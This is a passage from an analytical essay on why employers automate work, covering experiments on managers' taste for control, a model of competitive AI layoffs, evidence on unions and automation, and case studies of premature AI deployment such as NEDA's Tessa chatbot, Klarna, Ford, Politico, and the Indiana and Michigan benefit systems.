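NUMMI also helps in judging whether the wish for uniformity explains these choices. Adler found that the plant prescribed each job in far more detail than the old GM plant had, down to single gestures and seconds. But NUMMI had no industrial engineers to define methods, while the old plant had employed 82 industrial engineers. Teams of workers wrote the standards for their own jobs, agreed on them with the other shift and neighboring teams, and revised them when somebody found a better way.

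Uniform work therefore doesn't require taking decisions away from workers. An employer who wants only consistent results and comparable records should be willing to let the people who do the job write the procedure. An employer who insists that an office write it also wants something else, whether leverage, authority or just a specialist's knowledge. The wish for uniform records explains the electronic logs that the government imposed on truckers well, and probably much of ERP too. It doesn't explain much about General Electric's plant at Lynn, where managers took planning back from machine operators who, by Noble's account, had been producing less scrap.

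### Managers who like to decide

The managers at Lynn may simply have liked being in charge. Historians can rarely distinguish that motive from a wish for leverage over workers, but researchers can in laboratory experiments, because the participants have no wages to negotiate and no union.

In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) paired people as a principal and an agent, one of whom would choose a project for both. One project paid the principal most and another paid the agent most, but neither player knew at first which was which. Each paid for the effort of finding out, and more effort raised the chance of success. Whoever held authority then chose the project. The principal started with authority but could hand it to the agent, who would then usually work harder.

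In some versions of the game, the agent's favorite project paid the principal nearly as much as the principal's own favorite did. Delegating authority would then have raised the principal's expected income, yet principals did it only about 40% of the time. Their own forecasts of the agents' effort also made delegation worthwhile in most cases, so they weren't badly mistaken about the agents. They seem to have disliked being overruled. A principal who had found the best project and watched the agent pick another was less likely to delegate in the next round than one who had found nothing and received the same payment.

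The arrangement was also wasteful because between 30% and 50% of the players without authority made no effort at all, although a little would have cost them almost nothing.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured how much people value the right to decide for its own sake. In their game, whoever held the decision right chose a project and an effort level, which set the project's chance of success. Each principal stated the lowest effort from the agent at which she would hand over the decision. At that level, she was by her own account indifferent between keeping the decision and delegating it, and each option amounted to a gamble with known odds and prizes. The experimenters later showed her both gambles again, without mentioning who would decide, and asked what certain sum she would accept instead of each. If she valued the delegated gamble at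 117 and the other at 100, then by treating them as equal earlier she was in effect giving up 17 for the right to decide.

On average, principals valued the delegated gamble 16.7% more than the gamble they faced when they kept the decision. The difference was 7.1% when measured by the gambles' average winnings instead of their worth to the players. Of the 69 principals, 83% put a positive value on the right to decide, and that value rose with the sums at stake.

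The players were mostly students in Zurich who were giving up their own money, whereas a hired manager gives up mostly the shareholders' money. The same taste for control could therefore cost a company more, especially if its board is as compliant as GM's was. But companies often make large purchases by committee, and in experiments, teams that reached decisions smoothly put little or no value on control for its own sake.

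People may want control for reasons other than power over others. In *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) tested three possible reasons in France and Japan: independence from others, power over them, and self-reliance. Only self-reliance had a significant effect. A manager who values self-reliance might refuse to depend on a machinist's judgment even if the machinist had no union and could never strike.

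Control can also reduce effort without the person in control expecting it. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld had one player choose how much to give another, who received double that amount. The receiver could first set a minimum or leave the choice free. Most players gave less when the receiver set a minimum, and receivers who set a low one got less on average than those who set none. Later repetitions with real money found weaker reactions, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Still, an employer who introduces close monitoring might lose output by mistake, without wanting to weaken workers.

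The experiments show that some people will pay for authority even when leverage over workers can't be the reason, but they don't show how often managers do this at work. A good test would be to count how often managers in workplaces with no unions and plenty of replacement workers refuse to delegate when delegating would be profitable.

### Competition without a quarrel

Companies also automate because other companies do. In the 1980s people in the car industry asked "how many robots do you have?", according to Dartmouth's Tuck School, and magazines gave Smith awards for his vision. Imitation probably made GM's plan easier to approve. But companies that automate at the same time aren't necessarily imitating each other, because competition can push them all to automate even if each decides alone.

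Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model firms whose workers are also customers of their industry. Each firm that lays people off keeps all the wages it saves, but the laid-off workers' lost spending hurts every firm in the industry.

Suppose a worker costs 100 and AI can do the same task for 30, so automating it saves the firm 70. The displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost wage through a new job or benefits, which leaves their income 70 lower. Workers spend half of their income on the industry's products, so each layoff reduces the industry's sales by 35. If ten equal firms share the market, the firm that made the layoff loses only 3.5 of those sales, and its nine rivals lose the other 31.5.

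Suppose the cost of fitting AI into a task rises steadily from 0 for the easiest task to 100 for the hardest. Before that cost, a firm acting alone gains 70 − 3.5 = 66.5 from each task it automates, so it automates the easiest 66.5% of its tasks. If the ten firms decided together, they would count the full 35 in lost sales, which would reduce the gain to 70 − 35 = 35, and they would automate only the easiest 35%.

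In general, a firm automates a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, where *s* is the saving per task, *ℓ* is the industry's lost sales per task, *N* is the number of firms, and *k* is how steeply the cost of integrating AI rises. If the firms decided together, each would automate a share (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. The gap grows with the number of firms and disappears for a monopolist, which bears all the lost sales itself.

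In the example, each firm ends up 1.2 per job better off than if nobody had automated, but it would have been 6.1 better off if all ten had stopped at 35%. A firm that stopped there alone would be 3.8 worse off than at the start, because its rivals' layoffs would still hurt it. Even knowing this, each firm does best by automating more, whatever the others do, so a voluntary agreement wouldn't hold.

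Nobody in this model wants to weaken workers. Wages are fixed in its basic version, and there are no strikes or unions. The model predicts the most excessive automation in industries with many competitors, whereas the leverage explanation predicts it where workers are strong. These are often different industries, since unions have tended to be strong where there are only a few large employers.

As a rival explanation, the model is limited because its basic version assumes AI does each task as well as a worker. It explains why firms might automate too much, but not why they would accept errors. The effect also depends on workers buying a lot of what their own industry sells, but McCormick's molders didn't buy harvesting machines, and dockworkers account for almost none of a port's business. The argument is more plausible if AI displaces people across the whole economy at once, because every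 company would then lose customers.

### Do strong workers get more machines?

Statistical studies can test whether employers automate more where workers have more power. Their answers differ, partly because they measure power in different ways.

The most direct support for the leverage explanation comes from 2020 research by Giorgio Presidente, summarized in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023). He compared industries in different countries and found that those with more strikes later adopted more robots. The link was stronger in industries whose investments are hard to recover, where a strike threatens the employer most. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a 2025 finding by Li and colleagues that firms facing scrutiny over labor issues invest in AI automation rather than in other information technology. Both results fit the leverage explanation, but labor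 trouble can also raise wages, and then cost would explain the same purchases.

Belloc and colleagues examined 2019 data on more than 20,000 workplaces across Europe. Workplaces where workers had on-site representatives, such as a union or a works council (an elected body that management must inform and consult), used more robots and more advanced digital tools.

In many of these workplaces, employee representatives may have made new technology easier to introduce, rather than prompting employers to automate against strong workers. A history of strikes didn't explain the link between representation and automation. High wages are also an unlikely cause, because the link was stronger in countries that set wages centrally, where workplace representatives have less say over pay. For robots, the link came mainly from workplaces in industries with a lot of unpleasant, physically demanding work,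 which employees may be glad to give up. Much of the link also seemed to reflect the representatives' influence over training, working hours and the organization of work.

Employers whose workers have representatives may differ from other employers in other ways, so Belloc and colleagues also compared Italian firms just above and just below 15 employees. Workers in Italy have the right to set up a representative body only in firms with more than 15 employees, and firms close to that size should otherwise be much alike. Representation raised the share of firms that bought advanced digital tools by six percentage points and had no significant effect on robots. Firms with representatives also did more training and showed no sign of cutting jobs or replacing one kind of worker with another. The results varied with the method, and firms of about 15 people are weak evidence about a foundry or a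 port. Still, the results make it harder to believe that employers generally respond to organized workers by replacing them.

German evidence is less favorable to worker representation. Belloc and colleagues cite 2019 research by Genz and others that found works councils reduced the use of digital technology, except in plants with many physically demanding jobs.

Unions may also discourage investment of every kind, as the theory of hold-up predicts. In *Do More Powerful Unions Generate Better Pro-Worker Outcomes?*, Palagashvili and Sharfuddin (2025) reviewed 147 studies and concluded that companies facing powerful American unions spend less on equipment and research. Both work at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group, and their summary is more one-sided than that of Belloc and colleagues, who call the evidence on unions and investment mixed. Several studies that Belloc and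 colleagues cite found no reduction in investment, and one found that putting workers on company boards increased investment in physical capital.

Even where unions reduce investment, the leverage explanation could still hold, because a company might buy less equipment overall but choose more of the kind that replaces people. It might also relocate. According to one of the studies that Palagashvili and Sharfuddin emphasize, labor conflict accounts for about 55% of the fall between 1950 and 2000 in the share of American manufacturing jobs located in the Rust Belt, the old industrial region around the Great Lakes. Companies there invested less than companies elsewhere, and many moved to places with weaker unions. Employers who want to escape strong workers may more often move work, as Boeing did, than install machines, as McCormick did.

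### The machines that nobody wrote about

Case histories give a distorted picture of how often strikes lead to bad machines. Suppose that 100 foundries have a bitter strike and 900 don't. Half of each group buys a molding machine, and one in five of each group's machines turns out to be bad. Ten foundries with strikes and 90 without them then have a bad machine, which is 10% of each group, so the strikes made no difference.

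Suppose 100 foundries had strikes, after which ten bought machines that worked badly, 40 bought machines that worked, and 50 bought nothing. A labor historian who reads the newspaper reports, union journals and court files from the strikes may find the ten bad machines, each with an angry owner and a defeated union, but will probably never hear of the other 90 foundries. Working machines make a duller story, and foundries that bought nothing leave little to report. This is selection bias, because a case's chance of getting into the record is related to what the historian is using the record to test.

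McCormick's case offers a little evidence about manufacturers who turned a machine down, which is usually missing. Other manufacturers watched the molding machine in Indianapolis and reportedly wrote it off. Some of them must have had trouble with their own molders too, but nobody quotes them because they didn't buy the machine.

The evidence can also understate how often employers automate to weaken workers. An employer who wants a machine to weaken a union has good reason not to write that down, and Boeing's board papers became public only because of a legal case. Vendors publicize the machines that work. GM's robots are famous because they failed on such a large scale, so their example may make honest error seem more common than it is.

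A fairer test would list every employer that could have bought a certain machine and record what it paid its workers, whether it had recently had a strike, whether it bought the machine, and how well the machine ran. If employers accept worse machines to gain leverage, machines bought after a strike should perform worse on average than those bought by employers who paid the same wages but had no recent strike. The existing statistics can't settle this. Presidente measured how many robots companies adopted, and much of the research on unions measures how much companies invested, but neither measure shows how well the machines worked.

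## Are employers replacing workers with AI before it is ready?

Some employers have replaced workers with AI before it was ready, at least for a time. Most of these cases became public because the tool failed or the employer changed its mind, so they can't show how often AI fails. But the contracts, test results and executives' statements from these cases are enough to apply the three conditions.

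### The eating disorders helpline

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American nonprofit, ran a helpline for more than 20 years. According to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*, nearly 70,000 people used it in 2022. Five or six paid staff and two supervisors ran it with the help of at least 90 volunteers.

In the summer of 2022, helpline staff at the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) asked for more colleagues, regular training and a chance of promotion. Abbie Harper, one of the staff, wrote in Labor Notes' *A Union Busting Chatbot?* (2023) that they didn't ask for more money. NEDA later refused to recognize their union, so they petitioned for a vote. The NLRB's case record, *National Eating Disorders Association* (2023), lists five eligible voters, four votes for the union and none against. The NLRB certified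 the result on March 27, 2023. On March 31, the chair of NEDA's board told the staff that the helpline would wind down, "with a transition to Tessa", a chatbot, around June 1.

Psychologists designed the chatbot Tessa, with NEDA's funding, to help prevent eating disorders. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes its program as eight short conversations, on subjects such as body image and exercise, for at-risk women aged 18 to 30. Tessa selected its replies from scripts the team had written.

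Tessa had done fairly well at that job. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports a trial in which 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder either used it or went on a waiting list. After six months, those who had used it worried less about their weight and shape, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a small effect. Their odds of remaining free of an eating disorder were about twice as high.

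But the trial compared Tessa with no help, not with a person on a helpline. Tessa's designers also didn't intend it for people who were already ill. When they screened volunteers for the development study, they excluded anyone who seemed to have an eating disorder and told them how to reach NEDA's helpline.

Chan and colleagues also found that Tessa's most common problem was replying to messages nobody had anticipated. When it asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, one answered that it was when she was underweight and could see her bones, and Tessa praised her for recognizing the moment. The researchers read thousands of such exchanges and rewrote the scripts until only minor errors remained. A helpline gets far more unexpected messages than a course of eight lessons, and since the pandemic many of the messages to NEDA's helpline had come from people who were suicidal or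 suffering abuse.

The Tessa that the public used in 2023 differed slightly from the one in the trial because Cass, the company that operated it, had added a feature in 2022 that used generative AI to compose new answers. In late May, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder, asked Tessa for help. It suggested that she lose one or two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). NEDA took Tessa down on May 30, less than a day after Maxwell sent it screenshots. Cass said NEDA's contract covered the new feature, while NEDA said nobody had told it about the change.

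Tessa would have met the first condition, that the tool performed worse than an available alternative, even if it had never mentioned calories. The helpline couldn't respond at once to 46% of first contacts and sometimes took 6 to 11 days, but it offered replies from trained people, which Tessa couldn't. NEDA also knew enough to meet the second condition, though it may not have known about the generative feature. It had paid for the research, and in October 2022 it had forwarded another complaint to Cass, about Tessa telling someone to avoid "unhealthy" snacks.

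NEDA denied that the union was the reason. It said calls and messages had more than doubled, its volunteers had no crisis training, and new duties to report abuse and self-harm had raised its legal risk and insurance premiums. In June it added that closing the helpline and promoting Tessa had been "separate decisions", which appears to conflict with what the chair had told the staff.

The four days between the union's certification and the helpline's closure are weaker evidence than they seem that NEDA wanted to get rid of the union. NEDA had known about the union since at least the previous November, and few organizations plan such a closure in four days. The better evidence is that NEDA turned down its staff's requests for training and more colleagues, which would have addressed two of its own complaints about the helpline. But granting those requests would have cost money and left NEDA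 with the legal risk. An employer that only wanted to get rid of a union would also have less reason to give up the whole service, as NEDA did.

The union charged NEDA with unlawful dismissal and refusal to bargain. NLRB's *NEDA* (2023) shows that the agency approved the withdrawal of the charge on May 31, so no judge ruled on NEDA's motive. Leverage may well have influenced NEDA's decision, but nobody has proved it.

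### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, announced in February 2024 that a chatbot built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month. It said this equaled the work of 700 full-time agents and that customers were as satisfied with the chatbot as with people. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged to Bloomberg News that the company had relied too much on the chatbot to cut costs. Klarna began recruiting human agents again (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company … wants you back*, Associated Press).

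Klarna kept its chatbot, which articles about failed AI often leave out. A spokesperson told Hong (2026), in *‘AI rebounding’*, that the company had hired a "small number" of skilled people for complex and sensitive cases. In November 2025 Klarna said the chatbot was doing the work of 853 agents, more than at the start. The chatbot therefore resembles the hypothetical pharmacy's packing machine, which did well on routine orders and badly on odd ones, but unlike the pharmacy, Klarna noticed the problem and hired a few people. The first condition is met only for the difficult cases.

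Siemiatkowski cited cost. Klarna had signed a collective agreement in November 2023, under threat of a strike in Sweden, three months before it announced the chatbot's results. That timing is weak evidence of a labor motive, because most of Klarna's customer service agents worked for outside contractors and weren't the ones who had threatened to strike.

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia told 45 customer service staff that it no longer needed their jobs because a new AI voice system had cut calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. The union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologized, admitted that its assessment had been wrong, and let all 45 keep their jobs if they wished.

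The voice system may have handled its own calls well. The bank misjudged how much work would be left for people, which it could have checked in its call records. The union accused the bank of using AI as a cover for cutting costs, which is different from wanting to weaken the workforce. Removing 45 people from a staff of tens of thousands would also have done little to reduce the bargaining power of the rest.

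### Did Ford replace 350 engineers with AI?

Ford's own statements don't support headlines like Tom's Guide's *Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI*. In June 2026 many outlets reported that Ford had done this and was now bringing the engineers back.

In an account of how it improved the quality of its cars, Ford (2026) wrote that it had hired roughly 300 veteran engineers over the past few years. They run weekly reviews to find weak points in a design before it reaches the factory. In a statement to Rosenholtz, in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, the company said it had added more than 350 specialists "through internal promotions or new talent", so some of them already worked at Ford. TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short* reports that many others were former employees and that the hiring took three years.

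Charles Poon, a Ford vice president in charge of engineering, said the company had wrongly thought it could give AI its design requirements and get a high-quality product. Kumar Galhotra, Ford's chief operating officer, said the company had relied more and more on automated quality systems without getting the results it wanted. Fox Business' *Ford rehires experienced engineers after AI misses the mark* reports that Poon also said many veteran employees had left before Ford could use their knowledge to improve the tools.

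He was vague about why they had left. The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026) describes AI as their intended replacement, but that is the outlet's interpretation. Ford has cut about 5,300 salaried jobs since 2020, and it had financial reasons to do so. Its electric vehicle business had lost $3 billion in two years and expected to lose about as much again in 2023, according to Michigan Public (2023). The evidence is consistent with Ford letting experienced people go for several reasons and then trusting its software too much once they were gone. No executive has said that Ford dismissed engineers because AI could do their work, and nothing suggests that the company wanted to weaken them.

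Ford also has an AI system that has worked well. Smartphone cameras on the assembly line check hoses and electrical connections, and alert the operator to a fault before the part moves on. The system only detects faults, and a person corrects them. Ford says it uses more than 1,000 of these cameras in 33 plants (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*).

In 2026 Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's survey of problems in new cars. The engineers probably helped, but Ford had also replaced about two-thirds of its senior leaders in engineering, supply chain and manufacturing, and its largest improvement was in dashboard software. The survey covers only the first 90 days of ownership. By late June, Ford had issued 51 recalls that year, more than twice as many as any other carmaker, although recalls often concern older designs.

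### Politico's unedited summaries

The dispute at Politico, an American news organization, was about AI doing journalists' work, but neither side has said that anyone lost a job to AI. Politico's 2024 contract with its journalists' union required 60 days' notice and bargaining before the company introduced AI tools that would materially affect journalists' duties. The contract also required human oversight of any AI the company used to gather news.

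Politico then launched two tools without giving notice. One posted live summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate on its home page. The other wrote 500-word policy reports for paying subscribers. An arbitrator ruled in November 2025 that Politico had broken the contract. According to the NewsGuild union's press release *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the arbitrator found that no editor had checked either tool's output, that both tools made factual errors or misread their sources, and that Politico had not corrected the errors in the summaries. He wrote that if accuracy and accountability were the standard, AI used in this way "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output".

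That finding is better evidence on the first condition than most of these cases offer because it comes from someone who heard both sides, though the union chose which parts to publicize. He also said AI would win if speed were the goal. On the second condition, the union filed its first grievances in August 2024, so Politico had a formal complaint before it used the summaries again for the October debate.

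Politico skipped the notice period, when journalists could have used their leverage. It might have meant to deny them that chance, but a product team rushing to be ready for the convention would also have had a reason to skip it. The arbitrator ruled on whether Politico broke the agreement, not why. NewsGuild's *VICTORY* reports that Politico later agreed to shut both tools down, so they didn't weaken the union in the end.

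Staff at the National Abortion Hotline went on strike for 24 hours because their employer had refused even minimal limits on AI, and then ratified a contract with AI protections, according to their union, the Communications Workers of America. Helpline staff at the National Eating Disorders Association belonged to the same union, but when they lost their jobs, they had only just won recognition and had no contract to enforce.

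### Cost, haste or leverage?

Of these five employers, only NEDA left real evidence that it wanted leverage over its workers, and that evidence is circumstantial. Cost explains Klarna's decision and probably Commonwealth Bank's. Ford was too optimistic about its software, and Politico seems to have been in a hurry. None of the five cases has produced a document like McCormick's letter to the machine maker or Boeing's board papers.

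Such documents may exist but not be public, since most of the AI cases are recent and ended in an apology or a settlement. But the reversals are slight evidence against a leverage motive. Commonwealth Bank backed down when its union objected, and Klarna and Ford sought experienced people when quality suffered. If these companies had mainly wanted to reduce what workers could demand, keeping a poor tool would have served them better.

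### How often do employers change their minds?

Bussewitz writes that it is "hard to know" how common such reversals are, and that is the safest conclusion. Companies announce layoffs to shareholders, who may welcome the cuts, but have little reason to announce refilling the jobs. The more exact figures come from companies with something to sell.

SHL, which sells tests for assessing employees and job applicants, published a survey of 2,036 American and British adults in October 2026. Among the Americans, 19.1% said AI had replaced them and their employer had later asked them back. Across both countries, the share was 16%.

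The American figure can't be right if taken literally. About 160 million Americans have jobs, so 19.1% would be roughly 30 million people. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 54,836 announced job cuts in 2025 for which employers cited AI, and another 121,401 in the first ten months of 2026, or about 176,000 in total. Announcements miss many job losses, especially in small companies, but they would have to miss more than 99% of them for the survey figure to be right. Respondents probably either understood "replaced" loosely, for instance as losing one task or being moved to another team, or answered carelessly. Hong's headline also wrongly presented the figure as the share of replaced workers who are asked back.

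SHL's explanation is that employers automate jobs before properly assessing the people who do them. That may be true, but SHL sells such assessments, so it has a commercial interest in this explanation.

In a survey by the staffing firm Robert Half, 32% of American hiring managers whose organizations had eliminated positions because of AI said they had later had to reinstate the same or similar roles. That doesn't necessarily mean the AI had failed. When asked for reasons, 39% of those managers cited increased business, which could have created the vacancy even if the AI worked well. Robert Half also has a financial interest in the subject, because it earns money when companies hire.

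Forrester, a firm that sells technology research and advice, reports that 55% of employers regret laying off workers for AI, according to *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026). The number may come from Orgvue, a seller of workforce-planning software, which published the same percentage in April 2025. Orgvue found that 39% of the business leaders it surveyed had made people redundant because of AI, and that 55% of those leaders admitted to making wrong decisions about the redundancies. They could have meant that they let the wrong people go, not that they should have kept everyone. Forrester also predicts that employers will reverse half of all layoffs they attributed to AI.

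These sources also disagree about who gains when a job comes back. Forrester expects the jobs to return offshore or at much lower pay, which would leave workers with less leverage than before. SHL found that 51% of workers asked back wanted a substantial raise first, and 42% wanted written guarantees of job security. Neither firm compared what rehired workers earned before and after, so it's unclear whether they got the raises they wanted. If employers mostly refill the jobs at lower pay, they could profit from a layoff even when the AI fails, whether or not they planned to.

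### Layoffs ahead of the technology

Some employers cut jobs before they have a tool that can do the work. *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 1,006 executives around the world. Of these, 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and another 39% had made smaller ones. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had already put in place.

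The executives were describing their own motives, and "anticipation of AI" sounds better to investors than falling sales. Bussewitz also notes that some companies cut jobs to free up money for AI, without AI taking over the work. Challenger's count probably includes these layoffs along with those where AI did take over the work, so it overstates how many people AI has replaced, even though it misses unannounced layoffs.

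Layoffs made in anticipation of AI are easier to explain by employers' optimism about the technology than by a desire for leverage over workers. Still, talk of replacing workers soon may lead them to ask for less pay before any tool exists, just as Boeing's threat to build the 777X elsewhere lowered its workers' demands. Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, has predicted that AI will replace half of all white-collar workers in the United States. Nobody has measured whether such predictions hold down wages.

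### A tool can become ready after the purchase

Employers who expected AI to improve quickly have been right. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, in fields such as game development, architecture, data analysis and video production. The AI receives the client's brief and files, and its score is the share of projects in which human judges find its work at least as good as the professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test, the best system scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%.

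Suppose a company needs 100 such projects a year and pays freelancers $600 for each. It could try AI first, spending $80 a project on the software and someone to check the result, and send the failures to freelancers.

| | No AI | AI succeeds on 2.5% | AI succeeds on 41.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and checking | $0 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Freelancers | $60,000 | $58,500 | $35,220 |
| Total | $60,000 | $66,500 | $43,220 |

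Using the AI saves the company money if it succeeds on more than 13.3% of projects. In October 2025 it would have lost the company money, but 13 months later it would have saved more than a quarter of the cost. Other leading models scored about 21% in Anthropic's comparison, so the company would save money without using the best one.

Whether the first condition holds for a given job can therefore change within a year. Tessa's failure in 2023 and the errors in Politico's summaries in 2024 are evidence about the decisions to deploy those systems, but poor evidence about how a newer model would perform. An employer that bought too early might also look wise later if it could replace the model cheaply and its customers put up with poor results in the meantime.

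But the saving in the table depends on having one person who can recognize a failure and another who can redo the work. A company that dismissed both would pay only for the software and deliver about 59 bad projects out of 100. Canada's government made a similar mistake with Phoenix. The index also leaves out work that requires talking with the client, so a high score is little evidence that AI can run a helpline.

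Some employers have used AI profitably without replacing their workers. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents whose company gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and the least experienced improved most. The assistant used a model older than ChatGPT and far weaker than today's, but the agents could ignore its bad suggestions.

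## What does the record predict for AI agents in high-stakes work?

Customer support can tolerate some mistakes, but in high-stakes work an AI agent's error can take away someone's life, livelihood, liberty or access to an essential service. Few employers have used AI agents for such work long enough for courts and auditors to examine the results. But two American states gave simpler software a large part in deciding who received public benefits, and the resulting lawsuits produced unusually full records.

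### Indiana's welfare call centers

In November 2006 Indiana's governor, Mitch Daniels, accepted a plan to pay a group of companies led by IBM to process claims for food stamps, cash assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. He promised better service, less fraud and more people moving from welfare into work (Indiana Governor's Office, *Governor accepts recommendation to modernize FSSA eligibility processes*, 2006). He also expected the plan to cost about $500 million less over ten years than having the state modernize the system itself. State employees would still make the final decisions, applicants could still meet a caseworker in person, and each stage of the rollout had to succeed before the next began.

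Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, describe a welfare agency that shifted work away from its caseworkers. About 1,500 of its 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centers. Before the move, each caseworker had guided a set of families through the whole application. Afterward, software queued tasks for whoever was free, and a family that called twice spoke to two different people. By IBM's count, four service centers with satellite offices replaced 107 independent offices.

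A wrongful denial often developed like this:

1. The applicant faxed her documents, sometimes dozens of pages, to a processing center.
2. The center lost a page, couldn't read it or filed it under the wrong case.
3. Staff treated the gap as a refusal to cooperate and denied the claim.
4. The notice didn't say what was missing, so she couldn't correct the mistake and had to appeal or apply again.

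The center had about 11,000 unprocessed documents in December 2007, and nearly 283,000 documents were missing by early 2009. Call center workers who had fallen behind sometimes recommended denials just to make their work look timely. One woman missed a telephone interview because she was in the hospital with terminal cancer, and the state cut off her benefits even though she called to explain.

The Nation's *Want to Cut Welfare?* reports that denials rose by 54% compared with the previous three years. A recession was also increasing applications, so that figure alone doesn't show the new system's effect. Wu and Meyer have better evidence because the state stopped the rollout after 59 of its 92 counties, which let them compare counties with and without the system. A year after the change, enrollment had fallen by 15% for food stamps, 24% for cash assistance and 4% for Medicaid, relative to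 the other counties. How often people had to prove their eligibility again explains much of the gap between programs. Families on cash assistance had to do it every six months, and most people on Medicaid only once a year.

Existing recipients who lost their benefits tended to be the neediest, with lower incomes, less education and more disability. Among new applicants, those who dropped out were the less needy. Four years after the state scrapped the system, Medicaid enrollment in the affected counties was still 2% lower than elsewhere.

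Indiana's system therefore performed worse than the caseworkers it replaced. Officials could have foreseen this risk, because Florida and Texas had recently tried similar systems with poor results. Zach Main, who ran the project for the state, told Government Technology that Texas "thought they could replace seasoned caseworkers with $8-per-hour people off the street". Indiana avoided that mistake by moving its experienced staff to the call centers, but the task queue kept them from using much of their experience. While the documents piled up, the state extended the system from 12 counties to 39 in March 2008 and to 59 in May.

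Officials wanted control, but there is no good evidence that they wanted to weaken workers' leverage. Daniels had already ended collective bargaining for state employees by executive order in 2005, and the employees who transferred to the companies were promised pay at least as good as before. Officials worried that personal ties between caseworkers and recipients invited fraud, a concern an employer can have even about staff who could never strike. One caseworker had conspired with members of a church to steal $62,000 in benefits.

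### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched on MiDAS, a system that could accuse people of fraud and collect the money without any employee looking at the case. U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* explains the steps:

1. MiDAS compared employers' wage records with people's claims and flagged any mismatch.
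2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to answer online or 14 by mail.
3. If no answer arrived, it recorded fraud. It did the same if she chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if she had also said that she hadn't meant to give false information.
4. It sent notices demanding repayment and a penalty. She had 30 days to appeal.
5. If she didn't pay, it took her tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of her wages.

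Fraud differs from a mistake only in intent, and MiDAS had no way to assess intent. It also created mismatches by averaging wages over a quarter. Suppose a carpenter earns $7,800 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses his job and claims benefits for the other seven. Averaging assigns him $600 for every week, so he appears to have been working while he claimed benefits.

Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the people who sued, didn't answer a questionnaire that the agency had posted to her online account the year after her benefits ended. The agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380.

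The usual figures for the harm need careful reading. University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. But the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gave 40,000 as the number of people whose cases it was reviewing. The well-known 93% error rate applies to more than 20,000 findings the computer made alone. Staff had some part in another 28,000, and the agency had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed by May 2017. If the unreviewed ones were wrong at the same rate, about two-thirds of all the findings were wrong.

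The difference between 93% and 47.5% suggests that human involvement halved the errors but doesn't prove it, because the staff often applied the same rules as the software and may have handled different kinds of cases. Some reversals also happened only because an employer wouldn't supply weekly wage records, so they don't show that the claimant was innocent.

Michigan wanted its MiDAS unemployment system to pay only people who qualified, handle claims faster, and save money by eliminating more than 400 jobs, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System*. Bridge Michigan reports that the agency laid off 400 people, a third of its workforce, a year before it installed MiDAS. But at the time, the agency attributed the layoffs to falling unemployment and the resulting drop in federal money for those jobs, as Michigan Public (2012) reported. The layoffs would save about $35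 million a year and might have happened without any new software.

The officials had warnings. CSG, a consulting firm, advised that MiDAS should only recommend decisions for an examiner to review, but the agency let it make them. In a later opinion in the same case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan said that Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy unit, had unsuccessfully recommended against the rules for finding fraud. It is unclear which director he told. Sharon Moffet-Massey, the director from April 2014, said she knew of no real problems until staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. She had the automatic decisions turned off in August 2015, 22 months after they began. Nothing in the court record suggests that anyone chose MiDAS to reduce what the staff could demand.

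### A rule for deploying early

Indiana and Michigan had something in common that doesn't depend on leverage. People outside the agency bore most of the harm from mistakes. A simple rule shows how that can combine with leverage. An employer adopts a riskier system if

*C* + *L* > *s* × *p* × *H*,

where *C* is the cost saving, *L* is the gain from weaker labor leverage, *p* is the added chance of a serious harm, *H* is the size of that harm, and *s* is the share of it that the employer bears.

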